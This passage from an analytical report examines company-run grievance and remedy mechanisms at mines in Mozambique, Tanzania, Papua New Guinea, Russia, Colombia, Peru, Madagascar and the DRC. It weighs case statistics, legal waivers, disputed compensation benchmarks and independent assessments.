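Synergy's first review of the Montepuez mechanism covered June to November 2021. Claimants with resolved cases were generally satisfied. But the caseload was very high, and Synergy found severe delays in acknowledging, resolving and closing grievances. It considered these delays a major risk to the mechanism's legitimacy. The secretariat did not follow its own procedures and timelines. Elderly women and families in the resettled village often knew little about the mechanism or faced risks in using it. A second review, up to June 2022, found limited progress in providing remedy.

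Synergy also reviewed the new version for March to August 2024, which makes at least three reviews, although some accounts say that the monitoring ended before this one. By then Gemfields had dealt with many of the procedural faults but had not made comparable improvements to the remedies for serious abuses.

Later results come mainly from Gemfields itself. Its *Corporate Pillar Member Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the previous year's report give these figures for the new version.

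| | Launch in 2023 to end of 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grievances received | 2,736 | 388 |
| Within scope | 904 | 251 |
| Cases mediated | 126 | Not stated |
| Remedy awarded | 77 | 19 |

About 12,000 people live in the nine communities that the Montepuez mine may affect, according to the Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA), which runs a standard for mines and lists Montepuez for an outside audit. In under three years, the mechanism received roughly one grievance for every four of these residents, though some people may have filed more than once or come from elsewhere.

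Only 14% of the grievances within scope had gone through mediation by the end of 2024. Gemfields does not say how many of the other 778 it had rejected after investigation and how many were still waiting. Unlike Williamson's figures, then, its figures do not show whether the mechanism is slow or strict. Gemfields also uses mediation at its emerald mine in Zambia, where 167 grievances had closed by the end of 2025, four of them with a remedy, and 880 remained open.

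The company prioritizes remedies in kind over money. That may work well for a family that has lost its crops, but its value to the family of someone who has been killed is less clear.

The fall in grievances in 2025 has several possible explanations. The new version of the mechanism accepts only complaints about harm since 1 January 2019, and Gemfields later added a time limit for filing, with extensions for some types of complaint. Much of the early caseload may have been a backlog that had cleared by then, and some people may have given up. Protesters also damaged and looted community facilities, including the grievance office, during the unrest after Mozambique's disputed 2024 election.

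Less violence is an unlikely explanation, because Gemfields reported three gunshot deaths among people mining illegally on its land in 2024 and eight in 2025. The company does not say who fired the shots, so the deaths are not evidence against the guards in particular.

### Guards and police

The people the IGM Independent Monitor interviewed at Williamson in 2025 agreed that guards and police now committed very few abuses, if any, and most gave the mechanism much of the credit. This is the best evidence from either mine that a harmful practice changed, although on that visit the monitors did not manage to meet the magistrate, the senior police officers or the village development committee.

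The cause is less certain. The IGM Independent Monitor had already described a vastly improved situation in August 2023, when the panel had decided only a handful of cases, so the panel's decisions cannot have caused the improvement. The lawsuit, better training, or the guards' knowledge that someone was finally investigating may have caused it. The monitors identify no change in the guards' rules or deployment that came from a complaint. The mechanism stopped accepting new grievances in January 2024, so its caseload could not have revealed a later relapse.

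Gemfields' *Corporate Pillar Member Annual Report 2023* (2024) states a more ambitious aim for the company's mechanisms, to prevent abuses from recurring as well as to remedy them. The nearest thing to an effect on its guards is that some members of the security forces complained to the company that they hesitated to use force even when people attacked them, partly for fear of breaching its human rights policies. Gemfields attributes this to its strong messaging about the purpose of the mechanisms and to its extensive training. If that is right, a complaints office may restrain guards even when it rarely awards a remedy. Gemfields was concerned by the hesitation and brought in a consultancy in 2023 to give extra training.

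Guards at Gemfields' Mozambican operations face real danger. The company records between 800 and 1,200 trespassers a day, and in October 2025 a group of about 40 people killed two police officers at the Montepuez mine gate. But private guards also injured people mining there in 2024. Gemfields asked the security contractor to confirm that it had removed and disciplined the guards involved, and requested more training and better record-keeping. These are changes in practice, although the company does not connect them to any grievance.

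Gemfields has much less control over the police. Police officers lead the joint patrols, make the arrests and take no instructions from the mine. If the mechanism finds that an officer shot someone, Gemfields can provide a remedy and report the officer to the police commanders, but it cannot discipline him. Gemfields does choose its own security contractor and write the rules on force for its own guards. It could change either in response to upheld grievances, and publish the date and reason for the change.

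## Field investigations of company-run remedies at Porgera and North Mara

The Canadian company Barrick Gold and its subsidiary African Barrick Gold wrote the terms of the remedies themselves at two gold mines, Porgera in Papua New Guinea and North Mara in Tanzania, whereas legal settlements fixed some of the terms at Williamson and Montepuez. At Porgera and North Mara, people who wanted a remedy for violence by guards had to promise not to sue. Outside investigators later went to the two mines and asked claimants what they had received, what they thought they had signed, and what happened to them afterwards.

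### The Porgera programme

The Porgera mine opened in 1989, and Barrick took it over in 2006. Many people nearby have too little land left to farm, so they search the mine's waste dumps for gold. Over many years, guards, sometimes in groups of five or more, raped women they caught there and beat many of them. *Righting Wrongs?* (Knuckey and Giannini 2015) reports a three-year study by the human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard law schools. The clinics found that Barrick responded poorly to the allegations until 2010, when it commissioned an internal investigation. Barrick then dismissed 14 employees and gave the police 30 witness statements. Police arrested four people, but the clinics knew of no convictions by late 2015.

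In October 2012 Barrick opened a remedy programme called Olgeta Meri Igat Raits, or "All Women Have Rights". Barrick designed and funded it, an association Barrick had created oversaw it, and an Australian contractor, Cardno, ran the office. A claimant told her story to a Cardno officer, a former chief magistrate decided whether to accept the claim, and a review panel heard appeals. Claimants did not have to meet a court's standard of proof. The clinics found no evidence that Barrick interfered in individual decisions, so the programme kept the company further from its cases than the Latin American office did.

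The programme covered only sexual violence by mine employees between 1990 and 2010, and Barrick set a nominal closing date of May 2013 for new claims. Men beaten by guards and the families of people who had been killed could not use it. Coumans and Feeney (2014), in *Privatized Remedy and Human Rights*, point out that it also excluded women raped by police officers, although the mine housed, fed and helped to fund the police who guarded it. Coumans works for MiningWatch Canada and Feeney worked for the British group RAID, both of which campaign on abuses at Barrick's mines.

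By June 2015, women had filed 253 claims. The programme found 137 eligible and settled 119 of them, which the clinics often round to 120. Eleven women withdrew and negotiated separately, with help from lawyers at the American organisation EarthRights International. The remaining eligible claims lapsed, in at least some cases because the claimant had died. Thirty-one women appealed against a rejection and 19 of them won, so the first assessment was unreliable, at least in the contested cases.

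Barrick put the average package at 23,630 kina, about $9,250 at the time. Cash made up 15,000 kina of this, which the agreements called a business grant, and the rest paid for counselling, medical care, business training and school fees. The packages were nearly identical, whether one man had raped the claimant once or several men had done so on different occasions. Barrick said the lowest package was worth 23,040 kina, but six signed agreements cited by the clinics totalled between 20,180 and 22,780 kina. The clinics could not tell whether Barrick's public figures or the agreements were wrong.

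In return, each woman signed a legal waiver promising not to pursue any claim for compensation, or any civil action relating "in any way" to the sexual violence, against Barrick, the mine or the association in any country. An earlier version barred the women from taking part in "any legal action". Barrick narrowed it after critics objected that this might cover criminal cases.

The 11 women with American lawyers settled in April 2015. The terms are confidential, but people in Porgera widely reported payments of about 200,000 kina each. The women who had taken the standard package protested together, and in June Barrick offered each of them another 30,000 kina, although their awards were supposedly final. The offer more than doubled the value of the package but left it far below the reported payments.

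### What the two investigations found

The clinics conducted more than 130 interviews between 2011 and 2015. They spoke to women who had accepted packages, refused them or never applied, including some whom Cardno had suggested. When nobody volunteered favourable comments, they asked for them, and they checked accounts against medical reports and signed agreements where they could. However, the clinics had been investigating abuses at Porgera since 2006 and had testified about them before the Canadian Parliament.

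Barrick commissioned a second assessment from Enodo Rights, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. Aftab (2016) summarised the assessment's method and findings for lawyers in *Pillar III on the Ground*. He scored the programme on 26 indicators based on the UN criteria and international law, with advice from an external committee, and interviewed company staff, Cardno, experts, and successful and unsuccessful claimants. The full assessment includes the questions put to 62 women and their answers. Enodo Rights said in its *Letter to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre* that it had final discretion over the content and had already used that discretion to change the terms of reference.

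EarthRights International praised the survey but objected that Barrick alone had chosen the reviewer. The UN human rights office had recommended a reviewer whom the claimants and other interested groups also found credible. A consultancy that depends on corporate clients has a reason to please them. Even if Enodo resisted that pressure, companies will tend to rehire consultants who judge them favorably.

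Yet Enodo's worst finding was one a client was unlikely to welcome. The vast majority of the women it interviewed said that family members had abused them and forced them to give up most or all of the remedy. Aftab concluded that successful claimants were often worse off, financially and socially, than before they approached the programme. In *Olgeta Meri Igat Raits?*, Biersack, an anthropologist with long experience of the area, quotes the assessment's description of women whose husbands had left them and who had become "pariahs in their community".

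The clinics heard similar accounts in July 2015. The accounts are probably true, since two teams with such different loyalties reported the same thing. No case register would have shown the beatings, because they happened after the programme had closed its files, which would list 119 remedies as delivered.

Interviews are much weaker evidence of how many people a mechanism missed. In one community, Enodo found 13 women who believed they had valid claims but had not heard about the programme in time. Local activists told the clinics of scores more, but the clinics could not interview most of them, and these reports don't establish a total. Several women were also reluctant to talk to the clinics because they believed the waiver they had signed barred them from discussing their package or criticising Barrick.

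### Facts and standards in the Porgera dispute

The clinics and Enodo both found that the safeguards had often failed in practice, although their verdicts sound incompatible. Columbia Law School (2015), announcing the publication of *Righting Wrongs?*, called the process "flawed from the start", but the clinics also praised parts of the design, including free legal advice and decisions by a third party. Enodo's *Executive Summary* (2016) praised the design for its "rare ambition" and blamed errors in implementation for exposing women to a process they did not understand.

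Under Barrick's rules, every claimant could consult an "independent" lawyer for free. Her desk was in the programme's office, and several women thought she was Barrick's or Cardno's lawyer. She explained the waiver and the claims process, but according to EarthRights she did not find out what remedy each woman wanted and argue for it. One claimant recalled her saying that Barrick was "very giant like the mountain" and could not be challenged. EarthRights also reported that the office's interpreter summarised the waiver instead of translating it, and fell asleep in more than one session.

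Enodo held the association and Cardno responsible for such failures, while the clinics traced many of them to Barrick's decision to design the programme without the survivors. The clinics seem closer to the truth, because Barrick knew it was working in a remote valley where many claimants could not read, and a safeguard that works only when overworked staff follow a manual closely is a poor design for such a place. If Enodo were right, anyone copying the programme might only need better staff.

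The sharpest disagreement was over money. Enodo judged the remedies "equitable, even generous" by comparison with awards of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. One comparison was a 2010 case in which the court awarded $60,000 for non-economic harm to a woman whom Mexican soldiers had raped. Average income in Mexico was about six times that in Papua New Guinea, so Enodo scaled the award down to $9,804, which it called an adjustment for purchasing power.

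EarthRights replied that purchasing power is about what money can buy, and that $60,000 bought about as much in Mexico as $80,000 did in Papua New Guinea. The choice of method changes the result completely. The table shows this for the initial package and for the roughly 50,000 kina that women had received after the supplement, converted at the December 2014 exchange rate.

| Benchmark | Initial package (about $8,000) | With supplement (about $20,000) |
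|---|---|---|
| Scaled by average income: $9,804 | 82% | 200% |
| Scaled by prices: about $80,000 | 10% | 25% |

EarthRights was right on the factual question, because Enodo had compared incomes and not purchasing power. The rest of the dispute is about standards. Aftab (2016) replied in *Rights-Compatible Remedy* that he had applied international law principles on compensation that he had thought were undisputed. But it is hard to see why compensation for pain and humiliation should depend on average income, though compensation for lost wages reasonably might. On EarthRights' reading, Enodo's method means a company pays less when its guards rape poor women.

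The two sides also disagreed about why the women lost their money. Experts in Papua New Guinea had warned Barrick that male relatives would take cash. But many claimants wanted cash and international organisations supported them, so the programme paid cash. Enodo blamed that pressure for much of the harm, and blamed MiningWatch Canada for publicising a programme that local women's leaders had wanted to keep quiet. MiningWatch Canada published a critique of Enodo's report.

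No one disputes that the programme paid cash and that relatives took much of it. Interviews cannot show what would have happened if the women had received school fees or goods instead. Enodo's criticism about publicity fits poorly with its own finding that the programme could never have stayed secret in Porgera. EarthRights says that about 30 more women lodged claims after it, MiningWatch and the clinics visited.

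The underlying disagreement is whether a programme should follow expert advice or the claimant's wishes when they conflict. EarthRights argued that women should be free to choose cash even if some would choose badly. The clinics suggested assessing each woman's risks with her, then offering staggered or delayed payments, or relocation where necessary. That would have left the choice with her and made it safer, but it would have cost more than a standard package.

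### Barrick's reply and the 940 remaining claims

Barrick Gold told the clinics in reply that it had created the programme in good faith as a sensitive and quick supplement to the courts, after consulting local women's organisations and international experts, including the report's own authors. Claimants did not need evidence, and the programme ignored the legal merits of their claims, which is a serious point in its favour. The clinics thought that many of the women would probably have received nothing without it, and some women told them it had been a relief to speak and have someone listen.

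In a later statement, Barrick Gold relied on Enodo's judgment that the remedies were appropriate and generous, and that the compensation was complete under human rights law. The company also said the mine had since made reforms relevant to the findings, but gave no details.

Barrick and its part-owned subsidiary then commissioned the consultancy BSR, which had already reviewed the programme once, to recommend a way forward. In *In Search of Justice*, Jungk, Chichester and Fletcher (2018) found a backlog of more than 940 claims, ranging from unlawful killings and evictions to pollution and working conditions. They also described lingering tensions over the amounts paid to the women and the way the programme had assessed claims. They acknowledged that their report was not fully independent, since Barrick and the subsidiary had paid for it. BSR still regarded the women's remedy as unfinished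 three years after the last payment. Its ten recommendations included talks with the 119 women about their "remaining needs" and a reform of the mine's ordinary complaints office.

The record on prevention is more encouraging, but the programme contributed little to it. Barrick introduced new monitoring of guards and better training after its investigation, before any woman had filed a claim with the programme. These reforms followed years of pressure from local groups and foreign organisations. The clinics believed that the reforms had reduced violence by guards, but Barrick had not published figures to confirm this, and the clinics had also received some newer allegations of rape, which they could not investigate. The programme mostly dealt with past abuses, and its 2010 cut-off date made it poorly suited to detecting a relapse.

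### Offers and rejections at North Mara

At North Mara, villagers enter the mine to look for gold in waste rock, and Tanzanian police help guard the site. Barrick owned 64% of the operator, African Barrick Gold, which changed its name to Acacia Mining in 2014. Acacia acknowledged that 32 people it called trespassers died at the site between 2014 and 2016.

The law firm Leigh Day sued in London on behalf of victims in July 2013. Coumans and Feeney say the mine started its remedy programme only after the firm contacted the company about the coming case. Several victims reported that company representatives approached them in 2012 and urged them to drop the case and sign a waiver in return for a remedy. If that date is right, the case was still in preparation. Some who accepted said later that they received less than the company had promised orally.

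The programme remained secret until December 2013, when a waiver marked "Strictly Confidential" surfaced in the court proceedings. Coumans and Feeney visited the following summer and found that the company had compensated some of Leigh Day's clients, while other victims they interviewed had received no offer. They do not say in their brief how many people they interviewed, and they openly opposed the programme. But if the pattern they describe is accurate, it suggests the company cared more about shrinking the lawsuit than about finding everyone its guards had hurt.

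African Barrick Gold said that the UN criterion of transparency did not oblige it to disclose individual cases to the public, and that secrecy protected the victims. It also promised vouchers for independent legal help, but when Coumans and Feeney asked about them in July 2014, mine staff could not say how they would work or what they would be worth. The parent company, Barrick Gold, replied in *Non-judicial Access to Remedy at the Porgera and North Mara Mines*, accusing MiningWatch of ignoring its detailed answers and misrepresenting its efforts to improve both mechanisms.

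After Leigh Day's case settled in 2015, villagers who took complaints to the mine said it did not respond. According to RAID, the company cleared a backlog in late 2016 by rejecting more than 90% of the complaints. Acacia's annual report for 2017 supports this, recording that the company had rejected 109 of 117 cases about excessive force, or 93%. The independent panel at Williamson had rejected 59% of the cases it had decided by May 2025. The two mines may have received different kinds of complaint, so the gap does not prove that Acacia judged unfairly. But Acacia was judging allegations about its own guards, and it published the total without reasons for the rejections.

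Acacia began redesigning its grievance procedure in 2017 and invited some dissatisfied complainants and former plaintiffs to try the new one. As written, it had two stages. An investigations team gathered evidence, explained the process to the complainant and then held a "facilitated dialogue" with them. If the two sides could not agree, the case went to a hearing before a committee of three people, all of whom the mine had appointed directly or indirectly. If the committee found that the mine had harmed the complainant, the two sides held another dialogue, and if necessary another hearing, to settle the remedy.

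The investigations team also represented the mine at the hearing. The person who had visited the complainant at home, told him his rights and collected his evidence could therefore later argue against him. An appeal stage gives little protection under such an arrangement, even to a complainant who knows it exists.

Complainants told MiningWatch that the dialogue fell short of even this procedure. It usually consisted of one visit from a mine employee, who asked about their economic situation. None of the complainants had independent legal advice during these sessions or received the written report that the procedure required. Two thought the visit was their only chance to reach a settlement, because nobody had told them about the hearing.

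The new procedure received 48 grievances. The published categories account for 47 of them: 18 about security and human rights, 16 about land and property, and 13 about the environment. Acacia reported remediation plans for 19 of the 47 it had processed, but this total does not show whether the remedies were delivered or how many of the 19 concerned violence. In 2019 Barrick bought the rest of Acacia, and the procedure effectively shut down without a replacement.

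Another group of Tanzanians sued the mine's parent company, Barrick, in its home province of Ontario in 2022. In November 2024 a judge there declined jurisdiction and held that Tanzania was the more appropriate place for the case. By then, people with a grievance about violence at North Mara had also lost access to the company's redesigned procedure.

### The price of a legal waiver

Barrick argued that waivers make a settlement final. A company that can still be sued by someone it has paid gains little from settling, and may offer less or nothing. Barrick also said it wanted to stop claimants from recovering twice for the same injury. In its view, both sides had given something up in exchange for certainty, as in any settlement. Claimants may value that certainty too, particularly if the alternative is years in court.

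The UN human rights office accepted part of this argument. In a July 2013 opinion on Porgera, which Knuckey and Giannini quote, it said that companies should avoid waivers "as far as possible", but that international standards did not prohibit them. A company might require one at the end of the process for predictability and finality. The office also advised keeping waivers as narrow as possible in cases of rape and other gross abuses.

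Coumans and Feeney object to making any remedy conditional on a waiver. They think a company should not make victims give something up for a remedy it should already provide under the Guiding Principles. The clinics were more moderate, favoring a strong presumption against waivers that a company could overcome by showing that the claimant had bargained on roughly equal terms. They thought the company clearly could not show this at Porgera, where the women were poor, many could not read the document, and most saw no other way to get anything.

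The amount of compensation was also questionable. Barrick's lawyers had found that courts in Papua New Guinea awarded between 20,000 and 25,000 kina in comparable rape cases, and the programme's packages were in that range. But in exchange, the women gave up the right to sue in every country, including Canada and the United States, where awards would have been much higher.

The 11 women who left the programme also settled their claims, reportedly for about ten times the standard package. The clinics found no difference between what they had suffered and what the other women had, but the 11 had lawyers who could credibly threaten to sue abroad. Their settlements show how much the right to sue was worth. A waiver of that right can therefore be part of a fair settlement, but probably only if the claimant has her own lawyer who can advise her on foreign courts and is prepared to recommend refusing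 the offer.

The clinics proposed a simple alternative, which was to deduct the package from any damages that a woman later won in court. This would prevent double recovery without closing the courts to her. It would not give Barrick finality, so a company whose main aim is to avoid a trial will reject it. (An employer might similarly offer the rejected job applicant an interview if he promised not to sue over its screening software.)

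Even Aftab, who thought the waiver defensible under the Guiding Principles, listed it among the decisions with harmful side effects. Because the women could make no further claims, the programme had to provide a complete remedy, including compensation. He concluded that this had damaged the programme's legitimacy, predictability, equitability, transparency and compatibility with human rights, which are five of the eight criteria.

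The harm was more immediate at North Mara, where the people approached already had lawyers and a case in London. Most women at Porgera gave up lawsuits they might never have been able to bring. Each client who signed at North Mara also left fewer plaintiffs to bring the mine's use of force before a judge.

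## Comparative and interview studies of whether complaints change company conduct

The remedies at Porgera and North Mara mostly concerned past violence. Complaints about ordinary operations, such as waste, traffic and dead livestock, are a fairer test of whether complaints change what a company does, because the company can still alter the practice. People near the Sakhalin gas project and the Cerrejón coal mine, where Rees ran two of the 2009–2010 pilots, had many such complaints, and researchers have since reported on both sites.

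### Sakhalin's complaints office and the Green Wave protest

Wilson and Blackmore (2013) collected case studies of company complaints offices in *Dispute or Dialogue?* for the International Institute for Environment and Development, a research institute in London. One chapter covers Sakhalin Energy, which extracts oil and gas off the Russian island of Sakhalin and runs pipelines across it. Wilson wrote the chapter with the Russian anthropologist Natalya Novikova, who interviewed 30 people for it in 2011, half of them from civil society. Both had worked on earlier studies or plans concerning the project's effects on indigenous people, so they knew the island well but were partly assessing the results of their own advice.

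Sakhalin usefully makes the managers of each plant and pipeline responsible for complaints about it, so a complaint reaches someone who can change the operation. A similar arrangement at the Latin American mine created a conflict of interest, but Sakhalin's procedure adds independent mediation for unresolved cases. The company received 16 grievances in 2011 and addressed 14 by the end of the year. Eight of those 14 complainants signed a statement that they were satisfied.

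Sakhalin Energy handled about 150 grievances a year during the busiest years of construction, from 2004 to 2006. But it made no concerted effort to publicise the office until 2006, so the procedure was least developed in the years when people most needed it. Even later, many complaints went elsewhere. The company set up information centres in 23 local libraries, which had more than 4,000 visitors in 2011 but took in only three grievances in 2011 and 2012. In Poronaisk, visitors mostly submitted CVs to the company, though they also brought grievances meant for the government and the Russian president. The company also came into conflict with a co-operative of dacha owners, whose summer houses were near its gas plant.

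The office worked worst for the island's indigenous peoples. The pipelines were to cross the migration routes of Uil'ta and Evenki reindeer herds, and the Nivkhi fish in the same area. The company regarded the Nivkhi as only indirectly affected, which influenced how it consulted and compensated them. The three groups seldom used the complaints procedure. Anthropologists who reviewed the project for the company concluded that a procedure built around individual complaints sent by post did not suit these groups.

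The reviewers also learned that contractors' workers were hunting and fishing locally, against company rules, and that dogs kept at the camps had chased reindeer, many of which died. Management had known none of this, although the complaints office existed to collect such information.

Indigenous people instead joined environmentalists in a protest campaign called Green Wave. In response, the company hired specialists to write a development plan for the island's indigenous peoples. It also worked with indigenous representatives and environmental groups to compile a public list of concerns, and its scientists met them to agree on solutions. By December 2010, the company had closed 28 of the 30 entries and was still monitoring the other two, oil spill response and the grievance procedure.

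The list is the best evidence from Sakhalin that objections changed the company's conduct, because each entry had an agreed solution and the protest behind it is easy to identify. But the count comes from the company's own plan, and a closed entry does not necessarily mean that a practice changed. The agreed solutions also resulted from protest, although securing them was the complaints office's job.

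At least one smaller correction did start with the office. In Val, a mainly indigenous village, Russian residents complained that household waste from a workers' camp was draining into a stream, and Wilson and Blackmore report that the company resolved the problem. Anyone else who used the stream presumably benefited too.

In 2010 the company created a separate complaints procedure for the indigenous development plan, an agreement with the regional government and a council of indigenous representatives that funds social and economic projects. Indigenous residents are more willing to use this procedure than the general one, but most of the attention goes to how the money is shared out. Their environmental concerns had dwindled by then. A critic could attribute this to the company paying people to stop objecting, but the end of construction had also removed much of the disturbance, and the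 interviews are not enough to separate the two explanations.

### Cerrejón's goats and Colombia's Constitutional Court

During the pilot, complaints about goats killed by Cerrejón's coal train led the company to start drafting a new policy. BMZ's *Exploring the Remedy Gap in the Mining Sector*, a comparison of grievance mechanisms in Colombia, Indonesia, Peru and South Africa, reports that the office received 369 complaints in 2023, 13 years later. About 290 of them concerned harm to people's livelihoods, such as animals run over by the train or fishing nets damaged by ships in the port. The company rated 323 complaints as fairly complex, partly because they kept recurring. Most of these were about animals that had been run over.

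The office did very well by the usual measures. It resolved 338 of the complaints within the year, and the company surveyed complainants in 85% of the closed cases and found that 98% were satisfied. Yet the train was still killing animals. Deaths may be rarer than in 2010 despite the many complaints, since owners who expect a remedy have more reason to report each death, but the company treats them as a recurring problem. If the pilot's draft policy was meant to keep animals off the line, it has not worked well enough.

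Far fewer people complained to the office about the mine's larger effects. BMZ cites an earlier assessment by the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), an organisation of judges and lawyers, which found that about 85% of grievances concerned dead animals. Resettlement, land, and water and air pollution together accounted for about 200 cases.

People took many of these disputes to court instead. In 2016 Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld indigenous communities' right to consultation and consent. As a result, the company is consulting more than 420 communities and paying considerable compensation. In 2017 the court suspended changes to the Bruno stream, which it regarded as a vital source of water for the indigenous Wayúu. An outsider can trace these changes in conduct to dated court rulings. The changes are not entirely secure, because the mine's owner, Glencore, is now using an investment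 treaty to sue Colombia over the 2017 ruling.

The Las Bambas copper mine in Peru is an even clearer example of how little a complaints register can reveal. Its operator, MMG, has taken several steps to make its complaints office accessible, and the office has handled more than 1,600 cases since 2015.

| Las Bambas complaints in 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Local suppliers | 129 |
| Damage to private property | 34 |
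| Local employment | 5 |
| Environment | 3 |
| Community health and safety | 1 |

In the same year, protests and roadblocks stopped mining from 20 April to 10 June. Peru's Ombudsman, a public body that investigates complaints and monitors social conflict, listed nine active conflicts between the mine and nearby communities in December 2023. Most had begun in 2021 or 2022, and they concerned land purchases, unkept promises, environmental obligations and a lack of consultation. Some demands were partly the government's responsibility, but anyone who read only the complaints figures would still have thought that the mine's main problem was its suppliers.

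The offices at all three projects could deal with a dirty stream or a dead goat, but they had much less influence over where a pipeline runs, what happens to a river or whose land a mine takes. BMZ found that people in all four countries it studied likewise used company mechanisms for tangible, fairly simple harms that they could settle directly with the company, and mostly did not consider them suitable for serious abuses that affected whole communities.

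### Five ways of avoiding the cause of a grievance

Owen and Kemp (2023), in *Corporate Responses to Community Grievance*, argue that mining companies tend to avoid recognising the legitimacy and causes of grievances. They drew on a decade of research at more than 50 sites run by 20 large and mid-sized companies (25 in their introduction). Mining companies paid for some of this work, including audits and investigations. That gave Owen and Kemp a view of companies' internal workings that few academics get, but confidentiality kept them from naming many cases.

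They describe five recurring faults, or "pathologies", in grievance handling. The one they consider most widespread is **procedural fiction**, in which the written procedure differs from what happens. Their example is a foreign-owned mine in a one-party state in Southeast Asia. Its procedure set out clear roles and reasonable deadlines and appeared to leave complainants free to go to court. But when villagers refused the company's offer, the company passed the dispute to government agencies and joint committees, a stage the written procedure barely covered. A committee might send the case back to the people who had failed to resolve it, or officials might press the complainant to accept. Anyone who still refused risked detention in a place the state kept secret even from the family.

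That mine received relatively few grievances, although it had disturbed large areas of farming and foraging land over several decades. Fear is a better explanation for the low number than satisfaction. Owen and Kemp expect to find some gap between procedure and practice at almost every site, though presumably few sites are as dangerous as this one.

In **deferral by default**, staff register a grievance and then leave it. Site managers can approve only limited sums, so a dispute over a large area of land is usually beyond their authority. Customary landowners may also have to decide as a group before anyone can accept an offer. Meanwhile, the dispute grows. In Peru, Newmont tried to remove the Chaupe family from a farm in the way of its Minas Conga project. The family refused to leave, and the case became an international cause, with lawsuits and special inquiries. Like the site managers,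 a recruiter who receives a complaint about screening software has limited authority, since she cannot rewrite the software.

In **pressure release**, a company pays to keep the mine running when accumulated grievances threaten production. At Porgera, three decades of expansion had surrounded villages with toxic waste. The company proposed a pilot resettlement outside the mining lease. Families might have much more land and water there, but they would have weak land rights and face an extreme risk of tribal fighting. The company was unwilling or unable to protect them against the worst of these risks. Families considered the offer anyway because conditions in their villages were getting worse, so their willingness to move is poor evidence that the offer was fair.

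A **disconnected remedy** does not match the harm. For example, if mine waste ruins a river, the company may give each household a water tank. The tank holds a limited supply and needs maintenance, and the river stays polluted. In 2020 the Russian company Nornickel spilled 21,000 tons of diesel in the Arctic, contaminating indigenous hunting and fishing grounds. It announced compensation for affected families, along with housing, health, education and cultural projects across the region. According to Owen and Kemp, its announcements did not link this spending directly to the spill or to what people had lost.

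**Irremediability** is the stage at which the company and the complainant can no longer settle the grievance between themselves. The claimant may have died, or a larger disaster may have overtaken the claim. Owen and Kemp imagine farmers below a waste dam who spend years disputing compensation for their fallow fields, until the dam fails and buries hundreds of farms. Delays can also be very long. Rio Tinto abandoned its Panguna mine in Papua New Guinea in 1989, during a civil conflict, and gave up its shares in 2016. After residents complained to an Australian government body, the company agreed to fund an assessment of the mine's effects on human rights. Any remedy will depend on further negotiations, which the company has no legal obligation to fund.

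One of these faults can lead to another. Pressure builds over a neglected land dispute, a cash payment relieves it, and years later nobody can work out who owed what to whom. Owen and Kemp do not measure how common each fault is, and readers cannot check the cases they leave unnamed. Their account also does not cover what happened at Cerrejón, where none of the five faults is present. The company accepts that its train killed a goat and settles quickly, to the owner's satisfaction, but its trains continue to hit goats.

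### Company control where courts are out of reach

Critics of company mechanisms in African mining argue that a villager may have no alternative to a complaints office the company controls. She may be unable to sue at home because the courts are slow, distant, expensive or under political pressure. She could in theory sue in the company's home country, but she would have to pay lawyers there, overcome objections to jurisdiction and work out which subsidiary was responsible. The company designed the office's procedure, holds most of the evidence, appoints or pays the people who decide, and chooses what to offer.

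The UN criteria mainly describe how a process should work and let the company run it. A company can publish deadlines, translate its forms, open several offices and hold regular meetings while still controlling the evidence, the procedure and the outcome. On this view, even a well-run office can produce containment.

Resettlement at Kamoa-Kakula, a copper mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo, shows that a company can consult residents well and still control the outcome. Ivanhoe Mines and its partners agreed on new housing with communities near the site and moved them in 2018. Residents told Amnesty International and a Congolese group, IBGDH, that the company had informed them properly and taken their demands seriously before the move. But the houses did not match the agreement. They had no running water or electricity, although the company's staff housing had both, and about 4,000 people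 shared one new water source.

Residents described the company's engagement after the move as "non-existent". Ivanhoe disputes the criticism of the housing and says it replaced the straw huts of 162 households with larger, stronger concrete houses. Its 2019 and 2022 sustainability reports gave the numbers of grievances received and resolved, but not what people complained about or what they obtained, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone used the complaints procedure to ask for the missing water and electricity.

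Rio Tinto's mineral sands mine in southeastern Madagascar, known as QMM, is a much larger test. The mine, which Rio Tinto owns jointly with the country's government, began production in 2009. People who lost land to the mine and a quarry said compensation did not cover their land, livelihoods and sacred sites. The mine's waste dams failed three times in 2018 and 2022. In May 2022, after negotiations over the conflict, QMM agreed to put a grievance process into operation. By July, villagers had submitted more than 8,700 complaints seeking a remedy for lost land and livelihoods.

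Rio Tinto's written policy is better than most. It requires each mine to design its mechanism with local people and provide an appeal involving independent outsiders for complex cases. Each mine must also record what complainants think of the process and outcome, and share anonymised data with the community. QMM has published no detailed account of how its mechanism works, so outsiders can't check whether it follows the policy. A villager would want to know how many of the 8,700 complaints succeeded, what evidence was enough, and whether anyone independent heard the appeals.

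The evidence about water has come mostly from outside the mechanism. Since 2018, the Andrew Lees Trust, a British charity that supports the affected communities, has commissioned several studies, which found levels of uranium and lead above the World Health Organization's guidelines for drinking water. A fisherman could not have proved this himself, and a procedure that expected him to would give the company a decisive advantage. The trust's March 2024 analysis found that the contamination persisted and that QMM had not addressed it.

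The trust and its partner, Publish What You Pay Madagascar, also reported general dissatisfaction with the process and the compensation. Both organisations campaign for the communities, and theirs are the only public evaluations. If the company had better results, it could easily publish them. The mechanism did not end the conflict. The trust reported that police shot three people dead in October 2023 during protests over water and compensation.

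These cases are stronger evidence that companies control the process than that they meet the criteria while doing so. QMM and Kamoa-Kakula fall short on transparency. At North Mara, the mine took sworn statements from complainants without giving them copies, which breaches any reasonable reading of equitability. Strict compliance might well have helped the complainants, but the companies largely judge their own compliance and lose very little if they judge it generously.

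Laplante's team at New England Law in Boston spent six years reviewing the websites of 559 companies in 24 industries and sorted their grievance mechanisms into four groups (Laplante 2023, *The Wild West of Company-Level Grievance Mechanisms*).

| What the company offered | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published procedure open to anyone, with mediation, dialogue or similar help | 7 | 1% |
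| A published procedure open to anyone | 65 | 12% |
| At least an ethics hotline, often with few details | 434 | 78% |
| No identifiable mechanism | 53 | 9% |

Only three of the seven companies in the top group had published anything about the kinds of remedy they might offer or had given. The project focused on companies that had adopted a human rights policy, so the average company probably offers less. But websites cannot show how an office treats the people who use it, and some good local offices may have almost no online presence.

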